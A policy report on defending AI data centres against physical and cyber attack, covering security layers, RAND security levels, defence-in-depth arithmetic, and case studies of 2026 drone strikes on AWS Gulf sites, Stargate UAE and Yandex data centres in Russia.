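# Layered Security for AI Data Centres: How Governments and Companies Can Share the Defence Against Physical and Cyber Attack

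## What has to be defended at an AI data centre, and who defends it

An AI data centre is a facility used mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models on large numbers of specialised chips. The biggest clusters contain hundreds of thousands of these chips, along with the power, cooling and network equipment that keeps them working. Such a site costs billions of dollars and cannot be moved. It also holds model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

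Several parties share the protection of these sites. The operator runs the data centre, and the AI developer that uses it may be a different company renting some or all of the space. Police forces, intelligence agencies and, in wartime, armed forces do the parts of the job that no company can. Who should do what is still unsettled, partly because the subject is new. Greg Parker, who oversees data centre construction work at the consultancy FTI, told Bloomberg Government (*Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, 2026) that until recently "no one really worried about big boxes sitting in the middle of nowhere".

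### The layers, from the outside in

The first layer to defend is the perimeter, which consists of the fence, gates, cameras, patrols and the open ground before the wall. The site also depends on power lines, water pipes and fibre cables that extend beyond the perimeter, where the operator cannot guard them. Some companies now build their own electrical substations to reduce that exposure, according to Bloomberg Government.

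Locked doors, checkpoints and visitor logs protect the building inside the fence. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) describes what serious protection involves for a company worried about organised criminals or its own staff. Every route from a public space to the machines passes through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises for intruders about once an hour, and staff search for unauthorised devices about once a month.

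Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as power distribution, cooling, door locks and fire suppression. It gets less attention than the servers, although they cannot run without it. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that an attacker who compromised this technology could in effect shut down all the computers. Operators once ran much of it in isolation, but they now connect building management systems to wider networks so that staff can monitor a site remotely, RCR Wireless reported. This gives hackers more ways in.

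The computing equipment also has to be defended. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists the AI chips, the network cards and switches that join them, the firmware (built-in software) on each device, and the management controllers through which staff operate servers remotely. An intruder who takes over the management network can spread from one machine across the whole cluster. Checkpoints, the snapshots that a developer saves during a long training run so that it can resume after a fault, need particular care because each one is also a portable copy of the model. Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic between chips, so an AI cluster may lack the inspection points that a bank or an office network relies on.

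Insiders and suppliers affect the security of everything above. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021), which gives guidance for nuclear sites, sums up an insider's advantages as access, authority and knowledge. A guard supervisor, for instance, can tell a guard to skip a vehicle search. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable research idea without any file transfer. Suppliers matter because someone can tamper with a part before it reaches the site. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes cables, cooling and power systems among the items at risk, as well as chips.

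Other authors divide the layers differently. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts six, four of which this report treats as a single layer, the computing equipment. The choice matters less than whether somebody is responsible for each part. Operational technology is the part most easily left out of both the building engineers' and the computer security team's responsibilities.

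### To steal, to alter, to stop

An attacker may want to steal something from the site, alter something in it, or stop it working. Which layers of defence matter most depends on the attacker's aim.

The main theft risk is to the model weights. To prevent it, the most important things to secure are the computing equipment and the people with access to it, followed by the suppliers. A fence does little to stop a thief working over a network, but the building still matters a good deal because someone who can touch a machine can get around much of its software protection. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which helps defenders because nobody can memorise them and moving them out unnoticed takes effort. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because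 RAND had already counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights leaked irreversibly, and the best-resourced intruders often go undetected for years.

Tampering is harder to notice, because an attacker who manipulates training data or a saved checkpoint may leave the developer with a model that appears sound but has a hidden flaw. The layers that matter here are those through which someone can change the system: checkpoint storage, firmware, the management network, the staff who run them and the suppliers who ship updates. Controls that only stop data from leaving the building do not prevent tampering.

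An attacker can stop a site without access to the model, so defenders have to protect the perimeter, the building, the operational technology and the outside supplies of power and water. Stopping a site is also the attackers' aim with the clearest recent record. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, described attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war. The damage can reach well beyond the owner. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warned that, as American agencies build AI into their work, a disruption at a data centre could set off failures in other critical systems.

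The best-known scale, RAND's five security levels, covers only the first aim. It ranks systems by the attackers they can probably defeat. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional but opportunistic hackers. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. SL5 would plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

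RAND explicitly excluded sabotage and outages from the scope of its security levels, so a site could meet every SL5 requirement and still shut down because someone had disabled its cooling. Security can also conflict with availability. SL5 puts security first, forbidding engineers to plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. RAND's later study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, concludes that developers could build very secure sites for running models today with proven technology. Those sites would need limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which few commercial services would accept. Draft standards such as the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* are attempts to turn the levels into requirements that builders can follow.

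### When layers help

Layered defence, or defence in depth, means arranging protective measures so that an attacker has to defeat more than one. Its appeal is arithmetical. Suppose that three layers each stop 80% of attempts, and that they fail independently of one another. A fifth of attempts pass the first layer, a fifth of those pass the second, and a fifth of those pass the third:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

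Three independent layers that each let through 20% of attempts together let through only 0.8%. If a single failure opens two of them, only one working layer remains and 20% of attempts get through, twenty-five times as many. Even if that failure comes into play in just one attempt in twenty, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.8%, more than double the rate for independent layers.

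Designers can easily build in shared weaknesses by accident. One networked building management system may control both the door locks and the cooling, so a hacker who takes it over compromises two layers at once. In an example from the IAEA, an engineer installs a spare set of alarm equipment on the same network branch as the first, so the same fault disables both. In its handbook, the IAEA therefore recommends layers that require different methods to defeat, and backup networks that use different technology from the main network and are not connected to it.

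RAND's test of independence requires each layer to stay secure even if every other layer has failed completely. Reviewers test the layers one at a time and count the failure of any one as a failure of the system. SL3 requires two independent layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND attaches no percentages to them, but if each stopped 80% of attempts, as assumed above, two layers would let through 4%, four would let through 0.16%, and eight about one in 390,000, provided that they were independent. That is a very optimistic assumption for eight layers, which is why the test matters more than the number of layers.

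Layers also fail when the attacker goes round them, so the useful measure of security is the weakest route to the target. An attacker who can steal a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights from another server does not have to get through the defences around the first. Similarly, extra spending on network security does not make up for a loading dock that anyone can walk into.

An attacker who can make 100 separate attempts, each with a 0.8% chance of success, has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Hackers can often try again after failing, though physical intruders rarely can, so a layer has to detect and report attacks as well as block them.

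### Delay, detection and the guards

Physical protection depends on detection because barriers can only delay intruders until guards arrive. The delay remaining after detection must exceed the time the guards need to respond. The IAEA stresses that delay before detection does not count towards this, because no guards are on their way yet.

A hypothetical site illustrates the rule. An intruder needs 30 seconds to cross the fence, 3 minutes to get through the wall, 2 minutes to get through an inner door and 2 minutes to do the damage. The guards need 5 minutes to respond after the first alarm, including the time an operator spends checking that the alarm is real.

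| Stage | Minutes it takes | Minutes left if detection comes as it begins | Guards arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.5 | 7.5 | In time, with 2.5 minutes to spare |
| Wall | 3 | 7 | In time, with 2 minutes to spare |
| Inner door | 2 | 4 | 1 minute late |
| Damage | 2 | 2 | 3 minutes late |

Detection at the fence gives the guards enough time to stop the intruders. But if a cyber attack stops the sensors on the fence and the wall from working, the first alarm comes from the inner door, which leaves four minutes for guards who need five. The defence then fails even though every barrier is intact and every guard is on duty. The IAEA asks designers to plan for such a combined attack, in which the hacking and the break-in assist each other, and notes that the hacking may come long before the break-in.

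The same handbook supplies a formula for several sensors. The chance of interrupting an intruder is one minus the chance that every timely sensor misses:

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₖ)

where P₁ to Pₖ are the detection probabilities of the sensors that leave enough time. If the fence and wall sensors each catch 80% of intruders, the result is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. The sensor on the inner door does not enter the sum, however good it is, because its alarm comes too late. With the outer two blinded, the chance of interruption falls from 96% to zero. Interruption is also only half of the matter, since the guards must then win. If they would do so nine times in ten, the system as a whole works 86% of the time.

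Real figures are similar in scale. A US Defense Department design guide, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), gives a sample timeline of 8 minutes 39 seconds from the fence to the end of the intruder's work. The fence accounts for ten seconds at most, so its value is almost entirely in its sensors. The operator of the invented site could fix the weakness by moving guards closer, putting a separate sensor on its own network, or fitting an inner door that holds for more than three minutes.

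Defenders can also delay theft over a network. RAND suggests capping how much data each approved researcher can take out of the system that holds the weights, for instance at one gigabyte a month. At that rate, removing a one-terabyte model would take about 83 years through a single account, or 20 months through 50 accounts working together. RAND advises a wide margin because a compressed or partial copy may be usable. If a tenth of the data were enough, the 50 accounts could remove it in two months, and the security team would have to notice the theft within that time.

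The rule offers an operator very little against an attack from the air. A drone or missile gets past the fence, the wall and the inner door at once, and guards on the ground cannot interrupt it. The operator can still rely on hardening, meaning changes that make the building harder to damage, and resilience, the ability to keep working through damage or recover soon after it. Stopping the weapon in flight is the state's responsibility.

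### Why neither side can do it alone

Companies start out knowing the most about a data centre because they chose the site, wrote the specifications and employ the people who know which valve feeds which hall. In the United States, Bloomberg Government found that owners also decide what physical protection they want, with few outside requirements. The division of duties between companies is less clear in a shared building, where the landlord secures the premises and each tenant protects its own data.

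A company that loses its model weights loses property and perhaps customers, but it does not bear the harm to other firms or to national security. IAPS concludes that private firms are likely to underinvest in security for this reason. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes how a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards and redistribute it, and how a rival state could use the theft to wipe out years of technological lead.

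A well-run company can turn down a security measure that is worth more to society than it costs. In a hypothetical case, a breach would cost the operator $1 billion and the rest of society $4 billion, and a $30 million measure would cut the chance of a breach this year by one percentage point. The operator would decline the measure because it would save the company only $10 million on average, although the average saving for the operator and the rest of society combined would be $50 million.

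This argument has limits, because AI companies have strong reasons to protect their own property. A supplier of security staff told Bloomberg Government of a surge in enquiries in the spring of 2026. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* acknowledges these incentives but concludes that market forces will not be enough. The expected shortfall in security is largest against foreign states, because defending against them costs the most and the largest share of the loss falls on others. Delay makes the shortfall worse, because operators are building now and, as IAPS notes, security features are simpler and cheaper to build in at the outset than to retrofit.

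Governments have intelligence and powers that companies lack. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a security team that plans from published incidents will underestimate its opponent. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected companies to need help from their state's security agencies, particularly to reach SL4 and SL5. Governments can also vet staff against records that employers are not allowed to see. They control armed force and air defence, and in the United States only selected government agencies may jam or intercept drones.

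The timing rule makes the company and the state depend on each other. The IAEA notes that at some nuclear sites the operator runs detection and delay while the national police or the military provide the response, so the company controls one side of the inequality and the state controls the other. If the police in the example had needed eight minutes, no sensor on the fence could have saved the site, and the operator would have had to buy thicker walls to make up for a distant police station. American data centres already face a version of this problem. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* (Goldenberg, 2026) argues that local police commanders should take part in planning for these sites, and that the industry should help them train and prepare for emergencies.

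Giving the whole task to government would not solve the problem either. Foreign agencies have repeatedly broken into high-security government systems, and officials are unfamiliar with the sites. They may not even hear about a breach. IAPS reports that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone, without links to a foreign government. OpenAI made that judgement itself, although the government is likely to know more about foreign espionage.

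So some division of the work is unavoidable, and arrangements differ in how they answer five questions:

- **Who defines the threat?** Somebody has to decide whether a site must withstand a burglar, a criminal gang or a foreign state. In the nuclear industry the government writes this down as a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat.
- **Who pays?** If the operator bears the whole cost, it will tend to stop at the level that suits its own losses. If the taxpayer does, the operator has little reason to economise.
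- **Who inspects?** Independent layers may turn out to share a cable, and the people who installed them are badly placed to notice.
- **Who responds?** The answer fixes the response time, and with it how much delay the operator has to build.
- **Who restores service?** Some attacks will succeed. Spare parts, backup sites and the order in which customers come back online are much easier to arrange beforehand.

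## The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that Reuters described the first strike as the earliest known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company. These were general cloud sites, where banks, delivery firms and software companies rent computing power, but the services that failed included Bedrock and SageMaker, which customers use to run and build AI models. Officials in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have since begun to reconsider the design of a much more ambitious AI campus outside Abu Dhabi.

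### The strikes and the damage

The war began at the end of February with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. AWS (2026) wrote on its public status page that "objects" hit an Amazon data centre in the UAE at about 4:30 p.m. local time (12:30 UTC) on 1 March and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power supply and the backup generators while it fought the fire, and Amazon then had to wait for permission to restore power.

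The next morning, at 05:56 and 05:59 UTC, Amazon posted its first notices of trouble at a site in Bahrain and at a second site in the UAE. It attributed both to "localized" power problems. It did not tell customers that drones were responsible until the early hours of 3 March, about 36 hours after the first impact.

Amazon said that drones directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE in March and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Other reports count the sites differently. Fortune (2026) wrote that drones or missiles had struck all three, and some later reports combine the March damage with attacks in April. Iran struck in Bahrain again on 1 April, and the country's interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards later said they had "attacked and destroyed" the centre of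 Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* found no confirmation from Amazon.

Amazon reported that the strikes led to structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. The loss of the generators matters most for anyone designing such a site. Generators keep a data centre running when the grid fails, so the two supplies are meant to be separate layers. One fire led to the loss of both because firefighters needed all power to the building shut off.

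The Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Fortune reported that the American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude model for some intelligence functions. Amazon has regions all over the world, so this does not show which buildings host that work. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blames Washington for treating investment in these sites as a test of loyalty and then making them useful to its military.

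### Why the spare zones were not enough

Amazon groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. These are physically separate sites with their own power, cooling and network links, so that one can fail without taking the others down. Tom's Hardware reported that the strikes took out two of the UAE region's three zones. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame explained in Fortune (2026) that Amazon has generally arranged its services so that losing one data centre matters little, but if several fail, the rest may not have enough capacity for all the work.

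Amazon's multi-zone design largely held for the first seventeen hours. S3, its main file storage service, kept working normally after the first zone lost power because engineers had built it to survive the loss of an entire zone. Some networking functions failed, but Amazon reported that customers who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected. When the second zone went down, S3 requests to store and retrieve data began failing at high rates, and nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region, even in the third zone, which was still running.

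Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the failure to damage at several sites at once. Some invented figures show how much that matters. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1% chance of a long outage in a given year, and that the outages are independent. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

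Adding a 1% annual chance of a war in which the enemy hits two zones raises the risk to about 1.03%, roughly thirty-five times as high, and almost all of it comes from the war. Separate power lines and cooling plants protect against accidents, which happen at random, but an attacker who wants the region to fail will aim at the second zone because the first is already down.

The loss of two zones also disrupted the management console and command-line tools, which customers use to control their servers and would have used to move their work elsewhere. Amazon had partly restored the console by the evening of 2 March.

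Customers who tried to use the neighbouring country as a backup found that the war had disrupted services there too. Kong, whose software manages traffic between applications, tried to move its Middle East service from the UAE to Bahrain on 2 March but found that critical Amazon services there were not responding, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). By that evening it had a read-only copy running, so customers could download their settings but not change them. Amazon treats Bahrain and the UAE as separate regions, but both were within Iran's range, and problems began in Bahrain less than eighteen hours after they began in the UAE.

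### What came back and what did not

The outages reached banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the Gulf. Amazon's rented servers, file storage, databases and monitoring failed or ran badly. Engineers concentrated on S3, the file storage service, and DynamoDB, a database service, because many other services depend on them. They also looked for software fixes that did not depend on repairing the buildings. By 3 March this work let customers save and retrieve new files in the UAE, but full access to files saved before the strikes depended on physical repairs.

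Amazon repeatedly lengthened its estimate for the UAE as it learned more about the damage:

| Date | What Amazon told customers in the UAE |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Power should return within several hours |
| 2 March | Recovery will take at least a day |
| 30 April | Restoring normal operations will take several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in the first zone struck is beyond recovery |

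*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second zone in Bahrain went down in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore anything held only in that region. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the permanent loss as data held at two facilities, but by Amazon's account it covers one zone in the UAE and the entire Bahrain region. Amazon was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones, including the third, which it had reported in March to be operating normally.

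Most customers avoided permanent data loss because they had copies elsewhere or made them in time. Customers in Bahrain had about a month between the first and second strikes, during which Amazon urged them to leave the region. Amazon reported that most had done so before the region went down. In a statement during the fighting, it wrote that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. The software company Red Hat passed on similar advice in *AWS Outage* (2026), telling users to recover from remote backups, ideally in Europe.

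Customers who stayed had few options later. In September, the database company MongoDB warned users in its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that workloads in Bahrain could not run, be moved to another region or be restored from backup. In mid-November, eight months after the strikes, Amazon still listed both regions as disrupted and had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

### Who was responsible for what

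The UAE and Bahrain were responsible for air defence, but they also had air bases, ports and cities to protect, and no obvious reason to put a commercial data centre first. Public bodies also controlled part of the recovery, since Amazon needed permission to restore power at the first site.

Amazon was responsible for the buildings, the spacing of the zones and the backups that its own services keep. It had designed for the loss of one zone, and it acknowledged in September that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services could withstand. Whether that was a failure depends on what a cloud company should plan for. Nobody had publicly told Amazon that a data centre in the Gulf must survive an attack by a state. Without a public design basis threat like the nuclear industry's, the Gulf's cloud operators had to decide for themselves which attacks to plan for.

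Customers chose the region where their data was held and decided whether to pay for a second copy in another. A second copy costs money every month and is rarely needed, so a small firm might reasonably have gone without one. Other customers may have had less choice because of rules on which country their data must stay in. Amazon advised customers to pick a new region that suited these "data residency requirements". If a government requires banks to keep their data in the country, that data stays within range of missiles aimed there. Customers also cannot control who else uses their cloud provider, or how an enemy views those other users.

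Insurers carry part of the financial risk, but ordinary property policies commonly exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in October, pointed to the rising cost of insuring data centres in the Gulf as a sign that they will remain risky long after the war. On a $30 billion AI cluster, each additional percentage point in the annual premium rate would cost $300 million a year. Insurers could encourage owners to harden their sites by charging less for well-protected ones. However, insurance cannot recover lost data, and a payout cannot replace destroyed chips if none are in stock.

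There is little public evidence of any warning before the first strike. Amazon's notices mention none, though a government may have passed one on privately. The notices do describe close work with local authorities afterwards. Iran made a public threat before the April attack, announcing on 31 March that it would target American technology firms in the region, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). It hit Bahrain the next day, and then claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai. One day is enough to finish copying some files but not to move a business, so the damage in March was a more useful warning than the threat.

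### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming another target, Stargate UAE. The video showed a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Stargate UAE is a cluster of chips that will cost about $30 billion and draw one gigawatt of power. It is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank among its partners. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also attacked. The base's defences may give the campus some protection, but a weapon aimed at the base may also hit the campus.

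In October Iran's security chief widened the threat, saying that if fighting resumed, Iran would target data centres in the Gulf and the subsea cables connected to them. Martin argued that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google could not credibly promise customers that the disruption would not happen again.

The UAE had begun to review its plans soon after the first attacks. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report of 11 September, drew on six people familiar with the matter. Four expected a network of data centres across the country instead of the single ten-square-mile (26 square kilometre) campus. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and the most sensitive, such as those for military data, inside mountains. Three people described interceptors and jamming equipment, and one mentioned blast-resistant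 concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

These accounts come from unnamed sources and describe plans that could change. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the split as under way, but Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or what it would cost. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details. The first phase is expected to stay where it is, with some protection against air attack. There is also little sign of companies leaving. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June said the big firms "aren't going to walk away".

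The project also divides responsibility differently from Amazon's data centres. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser. An operator with that connection can expect the government to consider its requests for air defence, which a foreign cloud company cannot take for granted.

### Dispersal, burial, shielding and air defence

Dispersing data centres limits what one strike can destroy. When Amazon lost the first zone, customers who were using the others suffered fairly little harm. But Amazon had already dispersed its sites, and Iran still hit two in the UAE within a day. Sites spread across the same country would remain within range of the same weapons and might rely on the same subsea cables.

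It would also need spare capacity. For full service to continue after the loss of any two of ten equal sites, the other eight must be able to carry the whole load, so the owner has to build 25% more capacity than the load requires. If all five gigawatts cost as much per gigawatt as the first phase, the extra capacity would cost nearly $38 billion. Each site would still be worth more than $15 billion and would be as immobile as the original campus.

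Dispersal also makes guarding harder. A square campus of 26 square kilometres needs about 20 kilometres of fence, while ten square sites with the same total area need about 64 kilometres and ten guard forces. Dispersal works better for answering users' requests, which separate sites can do independently, than for large training runs, where the chips exchange data constantly and distance slows them down.

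**Burial** protects the chips well from drones and many missiles, but it does less to protect the equipment that connects them to the surface. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a five-gigawatt complex must remove almost five gigawatts of heat, using cooling equipment that needs outside air or water. It also needs incoming power lines. An attacker could therefore stop the site without damaging the chips by hitting its substations and cooling plant. Geography also limits burial, because the UAE is mostly flat desert and its mountains are in the north and northeast. Burial makes most sense for a small facility with unusually valuable data, which is reportedly what officials have in mind for the mountain sites. Developers also have to choose it before they build, because they can't move a finished campus underground.

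Blast-resistant concrete would help against near misses like the one in Bahrain, and the builders could still add some to the first phase, but it may not stop a direct hit from a heavy missile. The planned campus covered nearly 2,800 times the area of the historical average data centre, which is about 100,000 square feet, so the owner would have to choose which parts to armour. The Gulf strikes suggest starting with power, cooling and fire protection. Extra generators are useful only if firefighters can cut the power to one building without cutting it to the rest.

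**Dedicated air defence** is the only one of these measures that might stop the weapon before it arrives. It favours a single large campus, where the defender can concentrate its interceptors. Forty interceptors at one campus could stop forty drones if every shot hit. If the same forty were spread evenly over ten sites, each site would have four, and at least one of five drones sent there would get through. The UAE is reportedly considering both dispersal and air defence, although each makes the other more expensive.

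Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation, but it does little against a ballistic missile or a drone that needs neither. Defenders have to intercept drones and missiles some distance away, since falling debris can start a fire on a roof. The state would need to decide who gives the order to fire, who pays for the interceptor missiles, and whether the interceptors stay at the data centre when a city is under attack. Weapons at a commercial site would also make it easier for Iran to call it a military target.

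Keeping a copy of the data on another continent worked more reliably in the Gulf than any of these measures. An AI developer can cheaply store copies of its model weights in the same way, although it must then guard each copy. Replacing the computing power is much harder. As early as 1 March, Amazon warned of delays and shortages of some types of server as customers moved to its undamaged zones. A bank can move its software to Frankfurt in a day or two, but a developer that loses a one-gigawatt cluster is unlikely to find another one available.

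## Data centres in the war between Russia and Ukraine

Since the full-scale war began in February 2022, Russia has made private owners responsible for defending their data centres and threatened to take over sites whose owners failed to do so. Ukraine has copied government records to data centres abroad, with help from Amazon and Microsoft. By the autumn of 2026 each country was striking the other's data centres from the air.

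### The decree of August 2026

On 24 August 2026 President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 604, which lets the Russian government take temporary control of critical infrastructure whose owners do not protect it. Ukrainian drones had hit oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses over the summer. Meduza's *Putin signs decree allowing state takeover of Russian infrastructure* (2026) lists four grounds for a takeover: the owner failed to secure the facility, broke the state's security requirements, created a threat to the facility, or did not restore it after an attack. Ineffective measures against drones count as creating a threat.

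The government acts on the president's instruction, and control normally passes to Rosimushchestvo, Russia's federal property agency. According to *Critical Infrastructure Facilities Face the Risk of Temporary Administration*, a summary by the law firm Lidings, the agency gets all the owner's powers except the right to dispose of the property. It can take charge of the owner's shares and other assets as well as the facility, and its control has no time limit. The property's revenue pays for its upkeep.

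Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that business owners often paid too little attention to drone defence, according to Associated Press' *Putin decree lets Russia take control of infrastructure* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov promised that the state would use its power to take control of infrastructure sparingly and would not change who owned the companies. Abbas Gallyamov, a political analyst who once wrote speeches for Putin, saw the decree as an ultimatum to refinery owners reluctant to rebuild plants that drones had hit several times. A week earlier, Putin had also told the government to help rebuild damaged warehouses, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Signs Order Allowing Government to Seize Critical Infrastructure Following Attacks* (2026).

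Others expected the state to keep any business it seized. *Putin signs decree allowing state seizure of businesses hit by drone strikes* (Poukhli, 2026) reported that experts called the measure "hybrid nationalisation". Russia's record with foreign owners supports their suspicion. In three and a half years, the state had put the Russian assets of 34 foreign companies or groups under temporary management and had lifted it in only seven cases, according to figures in *Putin issues data center order after Ukrainian drone attacks* (Cole, 2026).

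The decree could in principle make operators spend more on security. The hypothetical operator in the first section declined a $30 million measure that would save it only $10 million on average. If declining it also raised the chance of losing control of a $3 billion site by one percentage point, the operator would lose another $30 million on average, and the measure would be worth buying.

That reasoning only works if operators know which measures will prevent a state takeover. Lidings notes that the decree gives no criteria for judging protection ineffective and no deadlines for repairs. *Transferring enterprises into temporary state administration if security is not ensured*, by Pepeliaev Group, another law firm, adds that the government need not warn owners or give them time to fix faults, and that the decree sets out no clear procedure for challenging a transfer. The firm suspects that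 meeting the existing legal minimum may no longer be enough. Russia has therefore made operators responsible for protection without publishing anything like a design basis threat, so they cannot tell whether a site must withstand one small drone or twenty large ones. Both firms advise clients to document their precautions, which might help a company keep its site but would not protect it from drones.

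### Which data centres it reaches, and who pays

The original list of covered facilities did not name data centres, but it included communications facilities and other facilities of particular importance to security or the economy. In early September, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarised Russian media reports that in practice the rules mainly affect data centres hosting systems for government agencies, banks and major service providers.

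Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the Russian hosting company RUVDS, said some operators had by then begun to strengthen defences around their external engineering equipment. This is a sensible place to start, since cooling units and generators often stand outdoors, where even a small explosion can disable them. Operators also planned backup communications and better protection against hackers. Elsewhere in Russia, owners and officials have tried anti-drone nets, metal barriers and smoke screens. In a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft conceded that many of these defences could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris.

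Operators pay first and customers pay later. Tsaplin expected a significant rise in capital spending that would eventually feed into prices.

The location of Russia's data centres limits how much protection the money can buy. A Russian brokerage counted 181 data centres in the country in February 2026, and much of their capacity is around Moscow and St Petersburg, increasingly within reach of Ukrainian drones. An operator that hardens one building there may only redirect the attack to a less protected neighbour. If the attack succeeds, customers have few alternatives, because data centres in both cities are full, according to Cole. Some companies were already considering moving data east of the Ural Mountains in 2023. The distance would make an attack harder, but the decree's threat applies to owners of existing sites, and the decree does not provide them with new ones.

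### The October strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

Yandex is Russia's largest technology company. It runs the country's best-known search engine, as well as taxi, delivery and payment services and a large cloud business. Over four days in October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of its data centres in three different regions around Moscow.

| Site | Date | Damage Yandex reported | AI supercomputers on site |
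|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo, Ryazan region | Night of 7–8 October | Complete halt | Chervonenkis and Lyapunov |
| Kaluga region | 9 October | Several modules disabled | None |
| Vladimir | 11 October | Complete halt | Galushkin |

The first strike started a fire on the grounds of Sasta, a sanctioned machine-tool plant that serves defence companies. Yandex has occupied part of the plant's former premises since 2014. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) noted that day that it was unclear whether the drones were aimed at the plant or the data centre. President Volodymyr Zelensky later acknowledged Ukrainian attacks on data centres and described them as retaliation. The data centre's location near the plant was still a poor choice for wartime, and hardening the building would not have changed that.

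Yandex moved work from Sasovo to spare capacity at its other sites within the day, although customers had trouble creating new cloud resources (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70% of normal. The next day drones hit Yandex's Kaluga site, which the company had previously called its most powerful data centre in Russia (The Insider, 2026, *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days, damaging major facility*).

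After the third strike, Yandex said its cloud platform was running in emergency mode. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that users had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and payments, and that the company's Alice voice assistant stopped working in some homes. The outages also affected retailers, internet providers and the Russian part of TikTok. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, but the company did not say how many lost service. The three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts.

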